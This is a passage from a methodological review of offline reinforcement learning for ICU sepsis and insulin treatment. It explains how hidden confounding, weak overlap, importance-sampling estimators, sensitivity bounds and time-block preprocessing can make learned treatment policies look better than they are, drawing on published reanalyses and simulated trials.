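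Patients' wishes can also confound the records. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors because a patient has moved to comfort care. Across studies, the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84%. A falling vasopressor dose can mean that a patient is recovering or that her family has agreed to let her die, and the records have no goal-of-care label to show which. An algorithm that treats the two cases alike will overestimate the danger of reducing the drug.

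The third assumption is overlap:

$$\pi_b(a \mid h) > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi(a \mid h) > 0$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy and $h$ the recorded history. Few doctors would withhold vasopressors from someone whose blood pressure stays at 45 mm Hg after three litres of fluid, so the records contain almost no evidence about what happens when they do. Adding more measurements to the state makes the second assumption, that there is no hidden confounding, more plausible, but it reduces overlap because fewer patients who received different treatments are alike in every measurement.

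### A drug that saves lives and looks deadly

A hypothetical example shows how far confounding can mislead. Half of 1,000 patients have a sign of severe illness, such as mottled skin, that doctors notice but nobody records. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in the severe group and from 10% to 8% in the mild group.

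| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

If doctors treated everyone, 24% would die (half of 40% plus half of 8%). If they treated no one, 30% would. The drug would save 60 lives per 1,000 patients, but a researcher who sees only the bottom row finds that treated patients died nearly twice as often (33.6% versus 18%). A larger database would make these two estimates more precise but would not correct the misleading comparison.

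Researchers can create the same problem by leaving the sign out of their definition of the state, even when the chart includes it. Lee, Zou and Kosorok prove that merging different histories into one record is harmless only if, for each treatment, the policy's probability of giving it divided by the clinicians' probability is the same for every history in the merged record. For a policy of treating everyone, that ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the severe patients and 1/0.2 = 5 for the mild ones, so the merged records can no longer show how the policy would perform. This is a concern for any policy that sorts thousands of patients into a few hundred states.

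### Reweighting the patients

Importance sampling uses these ratios to make the recorded patients stand in for patients treated under the new policy. The probability of a whole stay $\tau$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The same formula with $\pi_b$ gives its probability under the clinicians' treatment. Dividing one by the other cancels the starting condition and the patient's responses, which nobody knows exactly, and leaves only the treatment probabilities:

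$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\,w\,G\,]$$

The value of the new policy, $V(\pi)$, is thus the average of the recorded returns $G$, each multiplied by its weight $w$. There are two common ways to estimate it from $n$ patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i G_i, \qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

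Suppose the doctors in the invented case had recorded the severity sign. Under a policy of treating everyone, each treated severe patient has a weight of 1.25, each treated mild patient 5, and each untreated patient 0. The weighted deaths total 160 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 240, and both estimators give the correct 24%. If the records omit the sign, the drug seems to go to half of all patients at random, so every treated patient has a weight of 2 and both estimators give 33.6%.

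When few patients match the policy, ordinary importance sampling can give impossible values, while weighted importance sampling gives possible values that may rest on very few patients. Suppose a policy always specifies one action, and at each step clinicians choose that action half the time. Over 18 four-hour steps, the 72 hours that the AI Clinician covers, an average of one patient in $2^{18}$, or 262,144, matches at every step. Among 17,083 admissions, the chance of finding even one such patient is about 6%. If there is one and she survived, with a return of 100, ordinary importance sampling multiplies that return by 262,144 and divides by 17,083, which gives an estimated value above 1,500 when the maximum is 100. Weighted importance sampling gives exactly 100, based on that one patient. In general, the weighted form averages only the outcomes of patients who happened to match, which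 keeps its estimates within the range of the recorded returns but introduces some bias.

More agreement helps, but long stays still use up patients quickly:

| Clinicians match the policy at each step | Patients who match at all 18 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 40% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 80% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.0004% |

The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

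With severity recorded, the 500 treated patients in the invented case have an effective sample size of 320, because the 100 mild patients carry as much total weight as the 400 severe ones. The reduction can be far larger in real studies. An August 2026 study of MIMIC-IV had a cohort of 36,872 stays but effective sample sizes of 4.0 and 50.1. The standard error of a survival rate can be as large as 25 percentage points with four patients and 7 percentage points with 50.

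The effective sample size can be small even when there are few decisions per patient. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied the choice of clot-preventing drugs in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the cohort. Doctors had prescribed the most common of the six drug strategies 35 times as often as the least common.

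A high effective sample size is no evidence against confounding. In the invented case, leaving severity out of the records raises it from 320 to 500 and makes the answer wrong. A high effective sample size doesn't validate the estimated behaviour policy either. Pei and colleagues note that theirs, evaluated against itself, has an effective sample size of 500 out of 500 by construction.

Researchers can reduce the swings in two ways. Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so later disagreements do not erase earlier evidence. Capping limits the size of the ratios, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis study that rewards each fall in the SOFA score, combines the two and caps the ratio for each decision at 10, but the product can still reach 100 after two decisions and 1,000 after three. Per-decision weighting does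 not help when the only reward is survival at the end, because that reward is multiplied by the ratios from every step.

### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q evaluation avoids these products. It trains a model to predict the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

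The model can be fitted backwards from the end of the stay. It first learns to predict the final reward at the last step. Its predictions then serve as targets for the step before, and so on back to the start. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction over the patients' starting states, using the policy's own actions. Unlike Q-learning, this method does not pick the highest-valued actions, so it does not favor overestimates in the same way.

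The gain can be large. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that the learning algorithms' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. But fitted Q evaluation still has to predict the value of the policy's actions, and where clinicians seldom took those actions, it extrapolates from other patients. Errors at later steps carry back into the estimates for earlier ones, and the output has no warning sign comparable to a tiny effective sample size.

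The estimate can also change sharply with the reward. In one of Rhee's experiments, fitted Q evaluation first estimated that the learned stroke policy had an advantage over doctors of 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When the reward included a penalty for early deterioration, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted the part of each patient's result that a separate model could predict from the patient's condition on arrival, and the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

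Rhee attributes the fall to the original reward mostly reflecting how sick patients were at the start. Subtracting a prediction based only on a patient's condition on arrival cannot by itself change the true difference between two policies, because it lowers the value of both equally. But the new reward also left out the original's extra penalty for death and its bonus for recovery with little or no disability, so the experiment does not show how much of the fall came from errors in the fitted values. The low p-values of the first results did not indicate that the advantage would shrink.

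Doubly robust estimators combine prediction with reweighting. They start from the model's prediction and add a weighted correction for its errors on the recorded patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat V(s_0^i) + \sum_{t} \gamma^t w_t^i\big(r_t^i + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}^i) - \hat Q(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat V(s)$ is the model's predicted value of a state under the new policy, and $w_t$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$. Suppose the model in the invented case ignores severity and predicts 33.6% deaths for everyone under treatment, but the weights are correct. The death rate was 6.4 points above the prediction for severe patients and 25.6 points below it for mild ones. After weighting, each group counts for half, so the correction is −9.6 points, which lowers the estimate from 33.6% to 24%. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction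 errors average zero within each group, so the estimate is still 24%.

This protection fails when the model and the weights are both wrong, as they are if nobody recorded the severity sign. The estimate then returns to 33.6%. The correction can also vary widely because it uses the same products of ratios as importance sampling. This is how Pei and colleagues came to estimate a value for random treatment below the worst possible return. They computed their confidence intervals by resampling patients without refitting the models, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from fitting.

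The estimators can give very different values for the same policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* reports a value of 9.18 by weighted importance sampling, 18.42 by fitted Q evaluation and 17.80 by a weighted doubly robust method. The last two both rely on fitted predictions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is accurate.

### The E-value

Since records cannot rule out hidden confounding, researchers can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. The E-value is the smallest association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond everything the researchers adjusted for, to explain away an observed effect. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1 it is

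$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives two adjustments that matter for OVISS, the vasopressin study. A ratio below 1 has to be inverted first. And when at least 15% of patients have the outcome, an odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio, so its square root serves as an approximation. Between 28% and 44% of the OVISS patients died in hospital, depending on the dataset. The odds ratio for death when care matched the rule was 0.81, so the calculation is

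$$\sqrt{0.81} = 0.90, \qquad \frac{1}{0.90} \approx 1.11, \qquad 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

This reproduces the E-value that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. Applying the same formula to the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect shows how much confounding would make the result statistically inconclusive. For OVISS, that end is 0.91, which gives an E-value of about 1.27. In the Pittsburgh data, the interval already includes 1 after adjustment for hospital and unit, so the result is statistically inconclusive even without hidden confounding.

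The direction of a factor's associations also matters. Kalimouttou and colleagues describe a factor that raises both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death, which would hide a benefit. A factor that created a false benefit would have to make following the rule more common and death less common. Prompt drainage of an infected site might do this if the same attentive teams also started vasopressin early. A factor with both associations at 1.46 would not necessarily remove the effect, because that also depends on how common the factor is, but a factor with two equal associations below 1.46 could not remove it.

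In the invented case, the apparent harm has a risk ratio of 33.6/18, or 1.87, and an E-value of 3.14. The E-value is a measure of how strongly a hidden factor must be associated with both treatment and death to explain away the harm. The severity sign exceeds that value on both counts, since it is four times as common among treated patients and multiplies the risk of death by five. Judging whether a hidden factor that strong exists requires medical knowledge.

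The E-value depends on an accurate risk ratio, which policy values do not supply directly. Rhee reports an approximate E-value of 18.37 for the advantage of 0.0101 that later faded. He converted the advantage to a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error and exponentiating the result. With this method, a precise estimate of a trivial benefit can produce a very large E-value, so the figure shows little about resistance to confounding. Researchers who calculate E-values do at least address unmeasured confounding. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) cites a survey in which 52 of 69 comparable papers without E-values did not discuss it.

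### Bounds when hidden confounding is limited

An E-value treats care as a single exposure, but a policy makes many decisions, and a weak hidden influence on each can add up. Namkoong and colleagues demonstrate this with a treatment that has no effect. A hidden factor, present in half of patients, fully determines the outcome and slightly changes the chance of treatment at every step. Suppose that at each step, patients with the favourable factor have a 55% chance of being treated and the others have a 45% chance. After 18 steps, patients with the factor are about 37 times as likely as the others to have been treated every time. About 97% of the always-treated patients then do well, compared with half of all patients, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the treatment almost always works.

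Without some limit on hidden confounding, the records cannot identify a policy's value. With a limit, they can give a range. A widely used form, the marginal sensitivity model, compares the odds of treatment for a patient with hidden factor $u$ with the odds for all patients who have the same recorded state:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a \mid s,u))}{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a \mid s))} \le \Lambda$$

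If $\Lambda$ is 1, nothing hidden affects treatment. In the invented case, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild patients, so the true $\Lambda$ is 4. A researcher who knew this limit, but not who was severe, could infer that each treated patient should count for between 1.25 and 5 people, with the weights adding up to 1,000. Giving the lowest weight to all 168 treated patients who died yields 210 deaths, so the researcher could conclude that at least 21% of patients would die if everyone were treated. The other bounds are calculated in the same way.

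| Assumed limit $\Lambda$ | Deaths if all are treated | Deaths if none are treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 28%–42% | 15%–22.5% |
| 4 | 21%–58.5% | 11.3%–45% |
| No limit | 16.8%–66.8% | 9%–59% |
| Truth | 24% | 30% |

At an assumed limit of 4, the ranges contain the truth but do not show whether the drug helps. At 1.5, they are narrow and do not overlap, but they wrongly suggest that the drug is harmful, as they do at any assumed limit below about 1.87. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that an estimate is trustworthy despite confounding when the range is narrow. This holds only if the assumed limit is at least as large as the real one, which we cannot confirm from the records.

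Methods for sequences of decisions differ mainly in their assumptions about how the hidden factor behaves over time. Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful bounds by assuming that it affects only one known decision. Their example is the choice of antibiotics on arrival, after which the team follows protocols based on recorded measurements. They measure confounding by $\Gamma$, the ratio of treatment odds between any two hidden groups, which would be 16 in the invented case. In a sepsis simulator with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, their bounds showed that antibiotics were the better choice for values of $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which shrinks every good return and inflates every bad one by the full factor, no longer showed this at 1.75. The assumption is reasonable for a first dose of antibiotics, but hard to defend for vasopressors, which nurses and doctors adjust throughout the stay according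 to how the patient looks.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every step. They find the tightest possible bounds on a policy's value, so every value within them fits both the data and the assumptions. The hidden factor may be fixed for each patient or drawn afresh at each step, but earlier treatment must not change it. That assumption would fail if the hidden factor were how sick a patient looks, because treatment changes that. They also assume a process that runs indefinitely and settles into a stable pattern, which might suit a long-term condition but not an intensive-care stay, which ends in discharge or death within days.

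Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, adapt Q-learning to choose the action with the best worst-case value. They assume that the hidden factor depends on the past only through the recorded state. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether older measurements still help to predict the next state. In a MIMIC-III sepsis cohort, Bruns-Smith and Zhou found that older measurements did help, so they added two earlier states to the current one. The assumption rules out lasting hidden differences between patients, such as frailty. If those are the main worry, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise researchers to measure more variables rather than use their method.

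To choose a plausible $\Lambda$, they removed each recorded variable in turn and calculated how much the odds of treatment changed. The change corresponded to a $\Lambda$ of at most 1.42 in 90% of cases and at most 2.48 in 99%. As they raised $\Lambda$, the recommended treatment moved from fluid alone towards vasopressors. This calibration assumes that the hidden factors matter no more than the recorded ones. Doctors' direct impression of the patient may well matter more, and the severity sign in the invented case would require a $\Lambda$ above 2.48.

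Planning for the worst case also doesn't guarantee a good policy. In a simulation by Bruns-Smith and Zhou, ordinary Q-learning favored a treatment that looked good only because of confounding, and its policy had a true value of −2.34. The robust version raised this to −1.82 at a limit of 4, and to −1.57 with one earlier state included. Always giving the moderate treatment would have had a value of 0.

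*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) sets no numerical limit on confounding. It assumes instead that each hidden factor acts within one step and affects later steps only through the recorded state. A brief flare of symptoms might fit this assumption, but chronic frailty would not. For a single decision, the method gives the "no limit" row in the table, where each range is 50 points wide because half of the patients did not receive the treatment. Researchers can narrow the ranges if they know that some changes between steps are impossible. The method treats the probabilities in the records as exactly known, so a real study would have to add sampling error. Alvarez and Ferrando also describe a 2025 method by Tan that lets hidden factors persist over time but requires a stated limit on confounding in each period.

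Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, build a warning into the learning process instead of calculating a guaranteed range. They train several models of the hidden factor that all fit the records. In the invented case, one such model would contain a harmful drug and no hidden severity, and another a helpful drug and the severity sign. Both reproduce the bottom row of the table exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot choose between them. "Delphic" uncertainty is the variance of an action's value across these models, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of it:

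$$Q'_{\text{target}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\big(Q_w^{\pi}(s,a)\big)$$

Here $w$ indexes the models and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The team tested the method on more than 33,000 intensive-care stays by hiding 14 variables, including age, weight and diagnoses. Conservative Q-learning scored 68.2 with all variables visible and 59.3 with the 14 hidden. The Delphic version scored 62.2 with them hidden, recovering about a third of the loss, and had no advantage when nothing was hidden. The evaluation used the hidden variables to correct the scores, which a hospital whose records lack those variables could not do. The method also helps only if the trained models include one close to the truth, which is not guaranteed.

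### Instruments and proxies

Other approaches try to estimate the effect of treatment by using recorded variables with special properties. One such variable, called an instrument, influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and is unrelated to hidden severity. A hospital's habit of starting vasopressin early might serve, if similar patients reach hospitals with different habits. But hospitals that start it early may also find infections sooner or have more nurses, and these differences could affect outcomes too. Alvarez and Ferrando describe work by Chen and Zhang that uses instruments that change over time to improve a treatment rule. Even a valid instrument may leave a range of possible effects, because it provides little information about patients who would get the same treatment at every hospital.

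Proxies are recorded traces of the hidden factor. Frequent nursing checks, for example, may reflect a team's worry about how a patient looks. With suitable proxies on both the treatment side and the outcome side, researchers can in principle correct for a factor they never observe. The proxies must vary with the hidden factor enough to distinguish all its relevant forms. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that nobody can verify this condition from the data, and that the calculation is unstable, so small input errors can cause large errors in the answer.

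Missing outcomes raise a similar problem, since patients who drop out of the records may differ from those who stay. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) tests a correction on MIMIC-III sepsis data by hiding about 20%, 40% or 80% of the rewards, with each reward's value affecting its chance of being hidden. Its method had the lowest error at all three levels. A competing method based on weights failed because the weights had almost no overlap. The researchers could check the results against the true rewards, but they also chose how rewards went missing, and outcomes in real records may go missing differently.

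Bounds that are too wide to choose a treatment can still rule out options before an experiment. In another simulation by Bruns-Smith and Zhou, a learning algorithm that could experiment used bounds from confounded records to discard actions whose best possible value was too low. Over 250 simulated episodes, its total shortfall from the best policy was less than half that of an algorithm that started without records. A third algorithm, which used the same records but ignored the confounding, had a shortfall more than ten times that of the algorithm without records.

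## Reanalyses and simulated trials

Researchers have tested learned treatment policies through reanalyses and simulations. Reanalyses repeat a study with other reasonable choices to show how much the learned policy depends on the original ones. Simulations calculate what happens under doses that no real patient received. Many of the problems researchers found come from how studies prepare and score the records, regardless of the learning algorithm.

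### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Before the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman and 19 co-authors (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that they saw much promise in mining health records for better treatment policies, but they urged researchers to evaluate those policies carefully. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), including three who had built the AI Clinician, gave advice on using such records safely.

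In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a much harsher criticism, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They had asked for the code in October but received a link only days before they published, so they rebuilt the method from its description. They used 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III, the same layout of 25 actions, and one-hour steps (Sun and Tang's list of earlier work wrongly counts theirs among the four-hour studies). All the patients had received both fluid and vasopressors, and 40% died.

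With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, a mortality of 40% means an average return of about 20. The best policy in the reanalysis had an estimated value of 40, which would mean a mortality of 30%. But when Jeter and colleagues plotted its recommendations for one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours when the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that a single hand-picked patient proves nothing about a different model. They also found the patient's actual care odd, because the doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours while hardly increasing the vasopressor. They wrote that something outside the data probably explained this. That is plausible, but a policy that learns from such patients may copy the doctors' inaction in patients for whom the reason is absent.

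The reply was right that this was not a replication. Jeter and colleagues included only patients who received both treatments, so they left out the decision whether to start a drug at all, which Komorowski and colleagues call one of the hardest in medicine. But the strongest criticism concerns a graph in the original paper, so it does not depend on the rebuilt model. Komorowski and colleagues had estimated the value of four policies in each of their 500 AI Clinician models: the clinicians' policy, the learned policy, random treatment, and never giving fluid or vasopressors. In most of the models, never giving either treatment had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy.

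Both sides blame weighted importance sampling for this. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and receive neither treatment, and 15 of them die. The other 700 are severely ill and always receive treatment, and 175 of them die. Subtracting the percentage who die from the percentage who survive gives the clinicians' care a value of 81 − 19 = 62. A policy of never treating is evaluated only on the 300 mild cases, because only their care matches it. Its estimated value is therefore 95 − 5 = 90, even if withholding treatment would kill most of the other 700.

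The two teams disagree about whether the same flaw inflates the learned policy's value. Jeter and colleagues argue that bad outcomes in hard cases barely count against a policy that differs from the doctors there, because patients whose care did not match the policy get almost no weight. Komorowski and colleagues answer that their policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave, so a preference for untreated patients cannot be inflating its value. They add that the clinicians' policy is closer to never treating than the learned policy is, yet has the lowest value of the three.

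This rules out the simplest version of the criticism but does not settle it. The clinicians' value is estimated from every patient, while the learned policy's value is estimated from those whose care happened to match its recommendations. Neither side compares how ill the heavily weighted patients were with how ill everyone else was, which would be a direct check. Jeter and colleagues do overreach when they write as if the weighting had shaped the policy's training, since policy iteration works from counted transitions and uses no such weights. But the weighting did determine which of the 500 policies the team kept, and a policy could score highest by disagreeing with doctors mainly about patients who died.

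They also disagreed about the test on other hospitals' records. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than the policy recommended, but in the outside hospitals the same shortfall made no visible difference. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this partly to noise, since the MIMIC-III test group had only 3,417 patients, and partly to real uncertainty about whether restricting fluid does harm.

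They then pointed out that the graph averages the gap between given and recommended doses over a whole stay, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. The original paper had offered this graph as evidence that patients did best near the recommended dose. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the gaps without letting them cancel gives a different result.

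Only 2.3% of the 3.3 million patients in the outside database were included in the final analysis, which Jeter and colleagues took as a sign of poor records. Komorowski and colleagues had a better answer to this criticism, explaining that they had dropped any hospital whose records looked unreliable. Many hospitals did not record the running rates of infusion pumps, and the database held more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. Excluding such hospitals is safer than guessing what their patients received, although the remaining hospitals may not be typical.

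### Cause and effect inside a four-hour block

One of the criticisms, about the use of four-hour blocks, still applies. Jeter and colleagues described a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor is given, all within one block. The block's summary shows a normal pressure and a vasopressor, so an algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes.

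A timeline with invented numbers shows how the error arises.

| Time | Event | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | Patient stable | 74 on average |
| 08:30 | Reading | 72 |
| 09:30 | Reading | 50 |
| 09:40 | Doctor starts norepinephrine | |
| 10:30 | Reading | 70 |
| 11:30 | Reading | 72 |
| 12:00–16:00 | Patient stable on the drug | 71 on average |

The four readings between 08:00 and 12:00 average 66. A researcher can turn this morning into a state, an action and a next state in several ways:

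| How the researcher pairs readings with treatment | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading before the decision | 50 | Start norepinephrine | 70 |
| Average of the same block | 66 | Start norepinephrine | 71 |
| Average of the preceding block | 74 | Start norepinephrine | 66 |

Only the first row describes what the doctor faced. The state in the second row includes two readings taken after the drug had begun to work, an error known as look-ahead bias. At the bedside at 09:40, a system trained on such states would have only the readings of 72 and 50, so it would have to advise on a kind of state that its training data did not contain.

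The recommended remedy is to pair each treatment with the preceding block, as Sun and Tang do. The third row shows the drawback. The collapse that prompted the treatment falls in the same block as the treatment, so it looks like a result, and norepinephrine seems to have lowered the pressure from 74 to 66. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured this drawback in real records in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*.

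Frost and colleagues looked for such reversals in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which a nurse or doctor raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049 cases, a nurse or doctor lowered the rate or stopped the infusion after a low reading, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Sorting the records into blocks reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider blocks reversed more of them.

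The short delays make this almost unavoidable. If a high reading is equally likely at any point in a block, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour block about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour block about 94% of the time. Vasopressors also act within minutes, so sepsis records sorted this way probably contain many similar reversals, though the rate for sepsis can't be estimated from the insulin data.

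Averaging also hides dangerous values. Glucose readings of 3.2, 6.5 and 8.3 mmol/L average to a healthy 6.0, which conceals the episode of low blood sugar. Frost and colleagues found that blocks masked a significant share of both low and high episodes, and often merged several dose changes into one.

A larger database does not help, because averaging makes different histories look the same. Lee, Zou and Kosorok analyse this problem. A patient whose blood pressure fell to 50 and recovered has the same block average as one who stayed at 66 all morning, but doctors would treat the two differently.

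### One, two, four or eight hours

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* that shorter time steps would be better with unlimited data, for two reasons. The state would be closer to what the doctor knew at the time, which improves the adjustment for confounding, and the policy could respond sooner to changes. With limited data, however, the extra flexibility can make the learned policy unstable.

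Lu and colleagues considered one-hour and four-hour time steps both defensible for sepsis, so they trained the same kind of neural network on each. According to Sun and Tang, using one-hour steps changed the learned policy significantly. A hospital would therefore get different advice depending on which time step was used.

Sun and Tang compared step lengths more systematically by running the same procedure with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, of which 5.9% ended in death. Policies with different steps would normally be tested on different data, so they also evaluated every policy on records divided in each of the four ways. When a four-hour policy is tested on one-hour records, it repeats each action for four steps. A one-hour policy tested on four-hour records can select only one action per block, because those records lack the readings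 it would need to select more.

The table gives the estimated values, with 95% intervals, for policies built on the steadier estimate of the clinicians' behaviour, which is made by looking up similar patients. The highest possible value is 100, and the clinicians' own care has a value of 94.1.

| Step used in learning | Value on one-hour records | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour records | Effective sample size |
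|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence for this is thin. The intervals overlap heavily, and only one of the 16 combinations they tested with this method has an interval wholly above the clinicians' value, by 0.03 points. The near-identical values on four-hour records are also hard to interpret, because that test stops the one-hour policy from changing treatment within a four-hour block, and being able to do so is the main reason to use a one-hour policy.

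The study is more informative about how to choose among candidate policies. For every step size, estimated values were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as the sample size grew. A team that picked the highest estimate would tend to pick a policy that hardly any patient's care had followed. Sun and Tang guarded against this with a minimum effective sample size, but had to set it by hand for each step size because no accepted standard exists.

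The final policy's effective sample size also depended on how the clinicians' behaviour was estimated during training. It fell below the minimum in 9 of 16 tests with a neural network, compared with 2 of 16 with the look-up method. In the worst case, an eight-hour policy tested on two-hour records had an estimated value of 96.9, well above the clinicians', with an effective sample size of 2.2.

The study needed the same patients for all four step sizes, so it excluded stays shorter than eight hours. This may have removed patients who deteriorated and died quickly, for whom the timing of treatment could matter most. The learned policies also distributed doses very differently from the clinicians, which Sun and Tang say may limit the policies' clinical use.

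### A simulated trial of insulin dosing

Retrospective comparisons like this one use only estimated values, so they cannot show which step size would be best for patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone. Two used simulators and three tested their policies on people. In 43 of the 50, the researchers sorted or interpolated the data into regular time steps.

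To see how this affects a policy in use, they ran a trial in the UVA/Padova simulator, which models type 1 diabetes. American regulators accept it as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery. The 30 virtual patients (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children) differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how fast their stomachs empty. Eighteen supplied the training data, six were used for tuning and six for the final test.

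Each simulated stay lasted up to 48 hours. At every decision, the policy received the current glucose level, the insulin rate, the time of day and any recent carbohydrate intake, and set a new insulin rate. Frost and colleagues changed the simulator so that the next decision came after a random interval of ten minutes to two hours. The reward favoured glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L and included a large penalty if glucose reached an extreme that ended the stay early.

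A separate program, trained by trial and error inside the simulator, played the clinician. The team chose a version that performed at about 70–80% of its best, so that the records would show competent care with room for improvement. They prepared the same records in four ways and used each version to train conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, and plain imitation of the simulated clinician.

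| Training records | Preparation | Result with irregular decision times |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | Real decision times kept | Both forms of Q-learning clearly beat the simulated clinician |
| Ten-minute steps | A dose held for an hour becomes six separate decisions | Only implicit Q-learning beat the clinician, and only modestly |
| Two-hour blocks | Readings and doses averaged | No algorithm beat the clinician |
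| Four-hour blocks | Readings and doses averaged | Every algorithm did worse than the clinician |

Policies trained on four-hour blocks did up to 60% worse than those trained on the unprocessed records. The blocks harmed even policies that only imitate the clinician and don't search for high-value actions. When trained on blocks, these policies drove glucose to an extreme that ended the stay in nearly every simulated case.

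Algorithms trained on unprocessed records account for how long each dose runs by discounting later rewards by the actual time between decisions, as one version of the Insulin4RL policies did. An algorithm trained on ten-minute steps instead learns that it can always correct a dose ten minutes later. If the next decision comes after two hours, a strong dose meant for ten minutes runs twelve times as long.

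Frost and colleagues also had the policies make a decision every ten minutes. This should have suited the policies trained on ten-minute steps, but they still did worse than expected. The team suspects that treating a two-hour infusion as twelve decisions gives a policy twelve chances to make a small mistake and drift into situations that the records don't cover.

Frost and colleagues then used the simulated trial to check the accuracy of retrospective evaluation. They predicted each policy's performance from the records with fitted Q evaluation and compared the prediction with the policy's results in the simulator. The predictions were reasonably accurate for Q-learning policies trained on unprocessed or ten-minute records. For policies trained on blocks, the predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the real ones. The evaluation method was the same in each case, so the error came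 from the data. A team using ten-minute records could have seen that its policy was poor, but one using four-hour blocks would have had apparent grounds for a clinical trial.

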